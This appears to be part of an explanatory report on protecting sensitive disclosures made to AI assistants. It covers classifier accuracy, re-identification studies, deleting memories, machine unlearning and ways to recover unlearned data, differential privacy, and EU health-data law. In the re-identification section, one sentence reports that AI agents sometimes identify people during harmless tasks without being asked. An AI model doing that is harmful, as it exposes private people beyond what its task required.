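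### Recognising sensitive content

To catch the miscarriage disclosure, a company needs a classifier that judges what a message is about. It can use a language model or train a smaller model on labelled examples. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) tested a language model that searched for private disclosures in 43,081 posts written by AI agents. The model flagged 9,601 posts, 6,220 with high confidence and 3,381 with medium confidence. When the researchers checked samples by hand, 12% of the high-confidence flags and 41% of the medium-confidence flags were wrong. Among the posts the model did not flag, 1.7% contained a disclosure.

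If those rates hold for all the posts, the classifier found about 93% of the disclosures, and 78% of its flags were right. A company that acted only on the high-confidence flags would be right 88% of the time but would find only about 68% of the disclosures. The 93% is a rough figure because it depends on six missed posts in a sample of 361. It is also weak evidence of how well the classifier finds disclosures about illness, because only 2.4% of the posts with disclosures mentioned health.

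Even a filter with a small error rate makes many mistakes at the scale of a popular assistant. Suppose a company filters 10 million messages, 5% of them sensitive, with 98% recall. The filter catches 490,000 of the 500,000 sensitive messages and misses 10,000. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9.5 million ordinary messages, the company loses 190,000 of those.

The 98% figure is generous, because it is roughly what Privacy Filter achieved on identifiers in its best test. A filter with the error rates of Mollaeefar and colleagues' detector (69% recall, with 14% of ordinary chats wrongly flagged) would miss 155,000 sensitive messages and flag 1.33 million ordinary ones. Only about one flag in five would be correct.

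A filter is even less likely to catch every mention when someone discloses the same thing repeatedly. If someone mentions her depression in 40 messages and the filter has an independent 98% chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches them all is 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or about 45%. In practice the chances may not be independent, because a filter may reliably catch one person's way of writing and reliably miss another's. The missed messages could also be riskier than average, since filters tend to fail on unusual names and wording, and models memorize unusual text more easily.

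### What false alarms cost

Wrongly deleting 2% of ordinary messages before training probably does little harm, because engineers have plenty of other text. The harm is greater if most of the deleted messages are about one subject, such as grief.

When software filters what an assistant saves to memory, one deletion can matter a great deal. A filter that blocks health information would block "allergic to penicillin". Better accuracy would not fix this, because an allergy is health information. The company has to decide which health facts are worth keeping, and it could reasonably set the same software to delete them freely before training but ask the user before saving them to memory. OpenAI warns of the same problem with Privacy Filter. It says excess masking in medical and legal work can remove material that people need, and it recommends human review there.

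### Why people disagree about what is sensitive

A classifier learns from labels, so it can be no clearer about what is sensitive than the people who write them. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) measured how far people agree on what to mask. Guided by Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, they marked up 200 documents by hand, separating details that software must always mask from those whose sensitivity depends on the situation. A phone number, for example, is harmless in a public directory but not in a medical record. They then asked 85 people to mask some of the documents. The participants matched the researchers' labels for 89.4% of the mandatory items and 94.1% of the safe text, but only 47.7% of the items that depended on context.

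The same benchmark gave Privacy Filter 0.58 out of 1 and the strongest general models, equipped with tools, an average of 0.71. On the 48 documents that people had also marked, those models averaged 0.81 and the human participants 0.77. The models did well on the part of the task where people already agree. Their scores do not show that they have solved the problem of context, because the scoring normally ignores whether a model masks a context-dependent item and penalises it only for masking part of one.

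The disabled people whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether an assistant should remember medical facts at all. The risk of a disclosure also depends on the country, since an abortion that is legal in one can lead to prosecution in another. People in different countries confide different things, too. Zaman and Garimella put 16.9% of Brazilian users' personal messages under moods and mental states, compared with 5% to 10% elsewhere, and Nigerian users' messages more often concerned location and ethnicity. A classifier tested only on Americans' messages could fail on the subjects that other users raise most.

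A company might avoid these arguments by adopting the law's list of sensitive categories, but such lists omit much that people would want to keep private. The ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues collected show this. One described a user's fear of failing in major career decisions. Another recorded that a user relied on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

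These psychological facts were also easier to label. Two researchers agreed with each other on 96% of their labels for mental states and with GPT-4o on 93%, well above their agreement on the legal categories. Agreement may be higher partly because some mental states are rare, and labellers easily agree that a rare thing is absent. Still, the result suggests that companies could build a usable psychological category. The harder problem is that most of these entries record ordinary wishes, so a filter that blocked them all would remove half of the memory to catch a few painful sentences.

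Some disclosures are spread across a conversation, so there is no single sentence to remove. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, researchers gave a language model the profiles of 240 real respondents to a US health survey and told it to play each person in a chat about feeling low, treating personal information as private by default. Another model then tried to fill in each profile from the chat alone. It inferred at least one sensitive mental health attribute, such as depression severity or medication use, in 239 of the 240 chats, and all six such attributes in 45%. Its first guess was right for 76.5% of the attributes it inferred. A conversation about low mood naturally reveals something about mental health, and real people may be more guarded than a model playing them. Still, a filter that deletes explicit statements would leave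 most of these clues in place.

### Identifying the person from what remains

If a filter removes names but leaves the rest of the text, privacy depends on whether anyone can work out who the text is about. Ordinary details are often enough to identify that person. Many women may take sertraline after a miscarriage, but perhaps only one of them is also deputy head of a particular village school and started there in 2021.

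Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether language models could identify people from interviews with direct identifiers removed. They invented 822 interviews about using AI at work, drawing the interviewees' details from real people's public web pages, and told 15 set-ups of various language models, most with web search, to name the person. The best five succeeded in 47% to 48% of the interviews. For six of the set-ups, 89% to 97% of the answers given with high confidence were right. Without searching the web, three models could name 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

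The researchers then used a standard program to mask names, places and organisations in 143 interviews where at least one model had identified the person. The program changed only 0.42% of the characters, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The models' average success rate fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%. The program left in phrases that combined a job, a project and a length of time, which identified the person without naming anything.

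Stronger measures helped more. When Wen and Li replaced telling details with plausible false ones, average attack success fell to 34.2%, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. They also trained a small model to find the phrases that attackers had used, and deleting those phrases brought average success to 35.1%. Both methods damage the text. A model trained on the altered text learns the false details, and a letter with the job, project and dates removed may no longer make sense.

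These interviewees all had a public presence online, so the rates do not apply to everyone. For a closer estimate, Wen and Li examined 1,250 real, anonymized interviews that Anthropic had published and found 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. That share is small, but among the millions of de-identified chats a company might hold, it would include many people. Wrong guesses also do harm, because they attach one person's private life to another. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, by Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), adds that AI agents sometimes identify people during harmless tasks without being asked.

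An AI company needs no web search to identify an anonymous user, because it already holds other chats by the same person. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) studied services that forward users' messages to an AI company without their names. Using real conversations, the researchers matched each anonymous one to the known user's conversation that was closest in meaning. They set the matching to wrongly recognise at most 10% of people who were not among the known users.

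At that setting, the method correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, and for up to 10% of the 500 to 1,500 known users in the WildChat collection. People return to the same projects and subjects, so the topic alone can connect their chats. Someone with a rare illness might be as easy to match as a programmer with a distinctive project, though Pham and colleagues did not test this. Rewriting each message in a standard style, or replacing identifiers with placeholders, made almost no difference. So a company that detaches a chat from its account but keeps the rest of the account's history can sometimes reconnect the two.

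### Rewriting a question before sending it

Software could help users reveal less in the first place, instead of deleting words after the fact. Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield that predicts what ChatGPT might store from a message, warns the user, and suggests a wording that asks the same thing without tying it to them. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

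The researchers built it by having GPT-4o find personal data in 22,971 real ChatGPT messages and write an impersonal version of each message that contained some. They then taught open-weight models with 20 to 32 billion weights to do the same, either by fine-tuning them on data from five users or by putting ten examples in the prompt. For the main test, they gave GPT-4o about 36 pairs of messages and asked which message in each pair attributed less to the user. It chose the fine-tuned models' rewrite in 94.4% of cases and the prompted models' rewrite in every case. Two of the researchers judged that ChatGPT's answers remained useful for 87% of the fine-tuned models' rewrites and 91% of the prompted models' rewrites.

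About 34 of the 36 rewrites (94.4%) were less personal than the originals, but a less personal rewrite can still reveal the sensitive fact. The rewritten question about quitting cannabis still mentions cannabis and still comes from the user's own account. The test was also small, and GPT-4o may have favoured the models' style because it had written the rewrites they learned to imitate.

Rewriting works for requests that do not need the private fact. The woman in the example could ask for "a letter to my manager requesting Fridays off for medical reasons" and still get the letter she needs. Rewriting fails when the answer depends on the details. In one published example, a woman described her symptoms and a blood test result and asked whether she might have diabetes. The fine-tuned model's rewrite asked whether the user could have diabetes given their "personal data and symptoms", but left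 the symptoms out.

The tool also has to read the original message to improve it. Dash and colleagues ran their models on their institute's servers, and models of that size are too large for most phones, so a commercial version would probably send the disclosure to another company unless engineers made the models much smaller. Impersonal wording also protects a single question better than a series. Someone who asks several times a week how people cope after a miscarriage reveals a good deal about herself even if she never writes "I".

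## Can a disclosure be removed later, or its influence limited in advance?

Filters miss some disclosures, and people sometimes regret what they have told an assistant. Removing a disclosure later is fairly simple while it is in a chat log or a memory, because the company only has to find and erase every copy. A trained model has no such copy to erase, so engineers instead change its weights to stop it giving the information, but researchers have repeatedly recovered much of it. A company can also limit in advance how much any one text can change a model, with a mathematical guarantee, but this makes the model less accurate.

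### Finding every copy

Suppose the woman who takes sertraline deletes ChatGPT's note about it. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, the conversation in which she mentioned the medicine stays in her history. Memory can draw on past chats as well as saved notes, so the sertraline could come up again. Deleting only the conversation may not work either, because ChatGPT stores saved memories separately. She has to delete both. If she saved the letter as a file, or sent it from a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT, she also has to deal with the file and the email.

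| What she does | What it removes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Nothing, but ChatGPT refers to the fact less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a saved memory | That memory | The chat, and mentions in other chats |
| Deletes a chat | That conversation | Any separate saved memory or file |
| Turns memory off | No chats | Her history, from which ChatGPT may build new memories if she turns memory on again |
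| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT's future access to the app | Past chats that used the app's content |

"Don't mention this again" makes an unwelcome reminder less likely, which may be all a grieving user wants. It doesn't help someone who fears a data breach or a partner reading her account. She can't rely on the memory summary for reassurance either, because OpenAI says the summary may leave out some of what ChatGPT remembers.

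Copies also last for a while after deletion. OpenAI may keep logs of a deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, and the same limit normally applies to deleted chats. If she deletes the memory today and the chat a week later, a copy could last 37 days from today. Anthropic keeps data submitted with a thumbs up or thumbs down for five years.

### Summaries that outlast the original

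A company's own software can miss copies too. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid invented codes in long chat histories and had a model condense each history into key facts. They then deleted the code in several ways and tried to get the assistant, which ran on Google's Gemma 3 12B, to reveal it. In 50 histories, when they removed the code only from the original messages, the assistant still revealed it from its summaries in 21% of tests, the same rate as with no deletion. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned messages, deleting the summary, or replacing the code with a redaction marker each reduced the rate to zero.

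Summarising alone had reduced leaks by about 60%, because the summaries often left out the code. A model would probably omit a medicine less often than a meaningless string, so real disclosures could leak at a higher rate.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) told an assistant an invented secret, built a summary, deleted the original message and then asked for the secret once. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, repeated it exactly in about two thirds of cases. A matched control assistant that had never received the secret never gave it, which rules out guessing. The summaries joined the messages word for word, so a real product might retain less.

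In a separate test, Saleh and colleagues left only the parts of a code in memory, in separate records, and a public rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the whole code in 62% to 99% of cases. A search for the deleted text would have found nothing. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' tests of secrets spread over several conversations, each memory looked harmless on its own.

The remedy was to record which messages each summary came from, then rebuild every summary that depended on the deleted one. This reduced recovery of the deleted information to zero, but the researchers had designed their setup so that the record was complete. An assistant that keeps rewriting a single summary would need a similar history of where each fact came from, and that history can preserve what the user wants deleted. In Jarin and colleagues' tests of commercial products, some facts remained after deletion.

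### What it means to remove a text from a model

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, an overview hosted by Stanford, traces the research to the EU's legal right to erasure. Companies could apply that right to orderly records such as search results, but its drafters did not have trained models in mind.

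Suppose *D* is all the training data and *F* is the part to remove, such as one woman's chats. Unlearning is exact if

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\text{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)\big) = \mathcal{L}\big(\text{Train}(D \setminus F)\big)$$

Θ<sub>D</sub> is the model trained on everything, and *D* \ *F* is the data without her chats. Training involves chance, and two runs on the same data give different weights, so the equation compares the whole range of models each procedure could produce, written ℒ. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two ranges be close.

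Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want researchers to reserve the term "unlearning" for this comparison. Many methods called unlearning only stop a model from giving an answer. A company could do that without changing the weights, by telling the model to refuse or by filtering its output. This would protect the woman from a stranger using the chat window, but not from someone who obtained the model itself.

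### Exact unlearning by retraining

The direct way to remove a person's chats from a model is to train a new one without them. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) calls this infeasible for large language models, because every request would mean repeating the whole training run.

In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the computation needed for retraining. Engineers divide the data into parts called shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions. If one person's chats are all in one shard, only that shard's model needs retraining when she asks for deletion. Engineers can reduce the work further by training on each shard in slices and saving a copy of the weights after each slice. They can then retrain from the last copy saved before her data was added.

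With 20 shards, one request costs at most 5% of a full retraining. The saving shrinks quickly as requests arrive. If *k* people ask and their data lies in random shards, the average share of *S* shards that engineers must retrain is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}$$

With 20 shards, 50 randomly distributed deletion requests would require retraining 92% of the shards on average. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users could receive that many requests very quickly. The company could collect requests and retrain once a month, but users would wait longer for their data to be removed. It would also have to run 20 models for every reply, each trained on a twentieth of the data. This suits language models poorly because their ability depends heavily on how much text they have seen.

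### Changing the weights afterwards

Approximate methods adjust the finished model. Most balance removing the target against preserving everything else. To preserve the rest, they use a sample of other text called the retain set.

Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training step, so that the program raises the loss on the text to be removed:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{i \in F} \nabla_\theta \, \ell_i(\theta)$$

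The loss, −log *p*, has no upper limit. It is ten times higher at a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup> than at 0.01. Because the program is built to raise the loss, it keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped producing the text, and the changes damage the model's handling of other language.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. It multiplies the gradient for each reply by a weight, which in its simplest form is

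$$w = \frac{2p}{p + p_0}$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the original model's probability of giving the reply, and *p* is the current model's. The weight starts at 1. When the reply has become ten times less likely, the weight is about 0.18, so the program makes little further change to the reply's probability.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the numbers inside the model instead of its output. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, that later layers use. RMU minimises

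$$\lVert h_\theta(x_F) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \lVert h_\theta(x_R) - h_0(x_R) \rVert^2$$

The first term pushes the activations *h* for the target text *x<sub>F</sub>* towards a fixed random direction *u*, scaled by *c*, so the later layers receive noise. The second keeps the activations for retained text *x<sub>R</sub>* close to those of the original model, *h*<sub>0</sub>, and α sets the weight of this term. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), reports that RMU lowered a model's scores on questions about dangerous biology and hacking with little loss of general knowledge. The second term protects only what the retain set covers, so if the set contains nothing about antidepressants, removing one woman's sertraline message could worsen the model's answers about sertraline.

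### How researchers test unlearning

In TOFU, an early benchmark from 2024, researchers train a model on facts about invented authors, try to make it unlearn some of them, and compare the result with a model that never trained on those authors. They measure the probability each model assigns to correct answers relative to wrong ones, then run a statistical test of whether the two models differ. A score above 0.1 counts as a pass because the test does not detect a difference.

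*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) lists results for a Llama 3 model. The usefulness score combines nine measures of general ability.

| Method | Usefulness | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.62 | 0.000000000000002 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | Lower still |
| Gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set | 0.59 | Lower still |
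| NPO | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| UNLEARN | 0.60 | 0.26 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model and made it less like one never trained on the authors. Only UNLEARN passed. It finds and removes the part of the weights that carries the target facts. Lizzo and Heck invented it, so they had reason to present it favorably, though their paper also documents its failures.

MUSE, another early benchmark, uses books and news articles. It checks whether the model still reproduces passages, whether it still answers questions about them, and whether a membership inference test gives the same result as for a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues point out that several later studies did not compare against a retrained model. Without that comparison, a model that refuses every question gets an excellent score.

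*OpenUnlearning* (2025) combined these benchmarks and several stress tests in one toolkit. Xu and colleagues describe one of its results, in which a version of gradient ascent suppressed the target strongly but did badly on privacy because the resulting model had moved away from the retrained one. If a model assigns a text a suspiciously low probability, that also reveals that someone wanted the text removed.

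### Content that comes back

Many companies and hobbyists round a model's weights to fewer digits, a process called quantization, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Unlearning often changes weights only slightly, and rounding can undo the change. If a weight moved from 0.31 to 0.33, for example, both round to 0.3. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2025 that rounding to 4 bits could bring back unlearned content from the MUSE tests. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that this requires no special prompts or further training.

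Light retraining is harder to resist. Someone with the weights can bring back other "forgotten" facts by briefly fine-tuning the model on a small amount of related text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites work by Deeb and Roger in which leading unlearning methods lost most of their effect, with recovery rates above 88%. An outsider can't do this to a model that a company keeps on its own servers, but the company could do it by accident, since it routinely fine-tunes its models.

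The most relevant test for disclosures is *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which used records of 400 invented people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. The researchers trained a model to memorize the records, then applied five unlearning methods to some of them. After one of these, a form of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. The researchers still recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by picking the letter or digit to which the model gave the lowest probability at each step.

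The method had pushed the right characters to the bottom of the list, where they were as easy to find as at the top. If a company did the same to the sertraline message, someone with access to the model's probabilities could look for the medicine with an oddly low probability beside the woman's name. Quantization alone recovered little of this private data, so results from books and news do not necessarily apply to it. Xu and colleagues warn that comparing the model before and after unlearning can also reveal what engineers removed.

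Whether unlearning works can also depend on the language. Lizzo and Heck unlearned facts about TOFU's invented authors in English, then tested the model in several languages. It passed the unlearning test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi's own script. Unlearning in Hindi did not carry over consistently to the other languages. The study mainly tested one method, and others may do better or worse. Still, a company that acted on a Hindi speaker's deletion request and checked the result only in English could be wrong about whether it had worked.

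### Where the best methods stand

Newer methods fix some of these faults. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a method that keeps its effect on MUSE after rounding to 4 bits. It needs to alter only about 0.1% of the weights to become robust. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale* kept its effect on books but lost some of it on news, where the score for remembered knowledge rose from about 19 to 29 after rounding. *RepSelect* (2026) resisted both rounding and retraining on harmless text, which raised the probability of correct answers by at most 0.1 points. Fine-tuning on text closer to the target was still the strongest attack on every method that paper compared.

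None of this shows that a company could reliably remove one person's chats. The tests use invented authors, published books or dangerous science, and RepSelect targeted facts about biology that occur in many texts. A disclosure typed once usually leaves so little trace that testing could not establish whether unlearning had done anything. Unlearning would matter most for people whose stories recur across many chats, but those stories are harder to remove because a company must first find every version.

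Xu and colleagues also found few tests of whether removed information stays gone after later updates. In one experiment, researchers removed records from both the memory and the weights of a medical assistant. The memory then returned none of the deleted items, and the score on a membership test fell from 0.637 to 0.552, close to guessing. But the model still answered 73% of the questions about the deleted material correctly. Much of that may have come from general medical knowledge, so it is hard to say what a successful removal should look like.

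Some researchers avoid the problem by keeping facts out of the model's weights. A limited memory language model looks facts up in an external database, where engineers can delete them. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026), such a model almost never gave a deleted answer with its database switched off. With the database on, it still gave up to 13.6% of deleted answers in one set-up, because similar entries remained. With this design, unlearning becomes ordinary deletion, but finding all the copies is still difficult.

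Companies' published explanations don't mention unlearning. OpenAI and Anthropic describe deleting chats, not changing models already trained on them. For personal data in other training material, such as public websites, Anthropic says it has limited ability to find text about a particular person, considers each request under local law, and may decline. It invites people to send the reply that showed their data and the prompt that produced it. A user who worries that a model has memorized her chat, but has never seen it reproduce any of it, would have nothing to send.

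Companies offer to leave deleted chats out of future training. If the next model starts from fresh weights and no copies of those chats remain, this has the same result as exact unlearning, only later. If engineers build the next model from the old weights, or train it on replies the old model wrote, the chats may still have some influence.

### Limiting influence in advance

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. The computation here is training, and its result is the model. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data and any set of possible models *O*,

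$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

A small ε means that the model would have come out much the same without her data. The δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails.

The bound limits how much anyone can learn about whether her data was used in training. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the sertraline message was in the training data, or odds of 1 to 99. If ε is 2 and δ is ignored, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. That would raise them to 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%. This limit holds regardless of the person's skill, what else they know or how many questions they ask the model. Real attacks usually achieve much less.

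The guarantee does not stop a model from learning general patterns, so if someone asks about returning a cot, a private model could still guess that they have lost a pregnancy.

Engineers usually obtain the guarantee with a method called DP-SGD, which alters the ordinary training step in two ways. It first shortens, or clips, the gradient *g<sub>i</sub>* of each text *i* so that its length is no more than a fixed limit *C*:

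$$\bar{g}_i = g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right)$$

A text whose gradient is five times the limit shrinks to a fifth. This matters most for unusual disclosures, which tend to pull hardest on the weights. The program then adds random noise *z* to the total before updating:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \bar{g}_i + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

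The noise is large enough to hide whether any one text was in the batch, but small compared with the combined effect of many texts that change the model in the same way. Private training therefore needs very large batches. Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion weights, privately from the start. Each step used about 518,000 texts, with σ at about 0.61, and the run took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips.

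### Protecting a text or protecting a person

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion, but it applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. Google's engineers cut and packed documents into these sequences, and copies of a repeated document count separately. That may be reasonable for web pages, but a user with depression could fill dozens of sequences by discussing it with an assistant, and the guarantee would cover each sequence separately.

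In the simplest calculation, the ε for a group of texts is the ε for one text multiplied by the number of texts. With many texts, the 1% suspicion could therefore rise much further.

| Sequences from one person | Combined ε | Highest possible suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7% |
| 2 | 4 | 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 97% |

With four sequences, the guarantee is almost meaningless. To protect each person, engineers have to clip each user's total contribution, whether she wrote one chat or 500. This reduces what the model learns from frequent users and requires more noise or more people for the same ε. Engineers also have to know which chats belong to the same user, and a company that separates chats from accounts to protect privacy may have deleted that link. Even then, the guarantee would not cover what the woman's partner wrote about the miscarriage in his own account.

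Training with differential privacy makes some later deletion unnecessary. The resulting model is already close to one trained without any one of the protected texts, so it meets Yoon and colleagues' definition of approximate unlearning before anyone requests deletion. But this guarantee weakens as the number of texts to remove grows.

### What it costs

VaultGemma reproduced none of the roughly one million training passages that Google tested, while every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some. But it was much weaker on several tests than Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, and its performance was closer to that of GPT-2, from 2019.

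| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team put the gap at roughly five years of progress. Part of it comes from Gemma 3's newer training methods, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older data and recipe. VaultGemma was the largest open model trained privately from the start when Google released it, and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) still used it as an example a year later. It is far smaller than the models behind popular assistants, so nobody has shown how much private training would reduce performance at that scale.

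Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models also make more false claims. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles written after its original training, then had it write articles on the same subjects and checked the claims. For articles about AI products, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning lowered this to 33.8% at ε = 16 and to 31.6% at ε = 8, which is slightly below the 32.9% for the model before fine-tuning. The differences were smaller on science topics. People who checked a sample by hand also found that the source articles supported fewer of the claims from privately trained models.

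The noise spreads probability over more of the possible next words, which makes wrong ones more likely. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a private model learned a fact only if the fact recurred several times, and that under stricter settings it did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies they tested. The mechanism that protects rare disclosures also keeps the model from learning rare facts, so if only a handful of users describe a drug interaction, a private model is unlikely to learn it from them.

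A less demanding option is to pre-train on public text normally and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning on chats. VaultGemma's developers warn that this leaves the pre-training data unprotected, but it can protect the chats if they aren't used at any other stage of training. In Ramesh and colleagues' tests, private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what the model already knew. But the guarantee is weak at their settings, because an ε of 8 allows a 1% suspicion to rise as high as 97%.

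### Learning from counts instead of conversations

For some purposes, a company doesn't need to train on the text. Suppose its software counts how many users asked about St John's wort after mentioning an antidepressant and got no warning. Each user counts at most once, so one person can change the total by no more than 1. The company can add random noise of typical size 1/ε and release only the noisy total to its engineers.

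With an ε of 0.1, the count is typically off by about 10. If the true number is 12,000, the engineers still see a serious fault and can ask clinicians to write test cases for it. If it is 3, because the question concerned one small clinic, the noise hides those patients. The ε values add up over repeated questions, so 20 such counts about the same people have a combined ε of 2 in the simplest calculation.

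Counts can show where an assistant fails, but an assistant cannot learn from them how people describe low mood when they are embarrassed, or what made a reply hurtful. Someone also has to choose the questions in advance, so unexpected problems may go unnoticed. The software still has to read the raw conversations to count them, so the disclosure stays in the chat log at least until the counting is done.

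## When does the law treat a chat as health data?

In the European Union, the message about sertraline and the miscarriage is health data as soon as the company receives it, and the company generally needs the woman's explicit consent to use it. In most of the United States, the same message is ordinary consumer data unless a hospital, an insurer or one of their contractors holds it. A few states have moved closer to the European position since 2024. Courts in both places can order someone to hand over a chat log, whether or not it counts as health data.

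### Health data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone a company can identify. The message doesn't include a name, but the company can link it to her account. Article 4 defines health data as personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health, which includes the miscarriage and the antidepressant.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The same ban covers data that reveal religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing includes storing a message, reading it and training on it. Debt is not on the list, so a message about a €30,000 debt gets only the GDPR's ordinary protection, unless it also reveals something listed, such as fertility treatment.

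To train on the sertraline message, a company needs a lawful basis under Article 6, as it would for any personal data, and an exception under Article 9. AI companies often rely on legitimate interest as their lawful basis. They must show that they have a genuine interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the person's own interests don't outweigh it. But it is settled that neither legitimate interest nor performing a contract is an Article 9 exception.

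Most of the exceptions don't fit a private chat. One covers data that people have plainly made public, another covers medical care under a professional with a duty of secrecy, and a third covers research that has a basis in EU or national law. That leaves explicit consent. In 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, described this as an express statement of agreement. Accepting general terms or leaving a training setting switched on doesn't meet that standard.

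On a strict reading, the company needs an Article 9 exception even to answer her. She clearly wants the assistant to use what she typed, but she has not expressly agreed to let the company process her health data. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not decided whether typing the message is enough. The company could defend the reply most easily because she asked for it. A saved memory is harder to defend if she didn't ask for one, and training is hardest because it doesn't help with her letter. She also cannot consent for her partner.

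### Inferred facts and mixed conversations

The Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly in three rulings. *OT* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his interests, including his partner's name, for publication online. The judges held that a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation, so publishing it counts as processing special category data. By the same reasoning, a chat in which the woman asks how to return a cot and whether she can drink wine again could be health data, even though she never mentions a pregnancy.

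*Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023) concerned Facebook's collection of data about its users' visits to other websites and apps. The judges held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. If ChatGPT wrongly recorded that a woman taking sertraline for anxiety had depression, that memory would still be health data. The judges added that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, Article 9's ban covers the whole set. An unfiltered batch of chats fits that description well. They also doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' interests in a case like Facebook's. That doubt is relevant to training even when no special category data is involved.

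In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon. The judges held that a probable link to the customer's health was enough to make an order health data, even though the medicines needed no prescription and the customer might have been buying for someone else.

Anyone can ask what sertraline does, and the Court has not decided whether such a question is health data about the person asking. If it is, nearly every user's history contains special category data, and companies would need explicit consent for almost everything an assistant does. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne took a narrower approach and refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users. It reasoned that users had made their own sensitive facts public, and that the ban covered other people mentioned in the posts only once they asked Meta to remove the data.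 The first argument does not apply to private chats, but the second could help a company defend training on what the woman wrote about her partner, if other courts accept it.

### Whether the trained model is personal data

Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data still contains them. Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, gives a case-by-case test. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could obtain training data about a person from it, either by extracting the data or, even by accident, through ordinary queries. Regulators must consider every method that the company or an outsider is reasonably likely to use.

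A general assistant that trained once on the sertraline message might pass the test, since Hayes and colleagues could not practically extract even texts that a strong method had correctly identified as training data. The model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on Yale's patient records would almost certainly fail, because it reproduced 901 names. The test is hard to apply to models between these two because companies publish little about how often their models repeat chats. Regulators have also disagreed, with Hamburg's data protection commissioner arguing in July 2024 that language models store no personal data at all. The Opinion does not analyse special category data.

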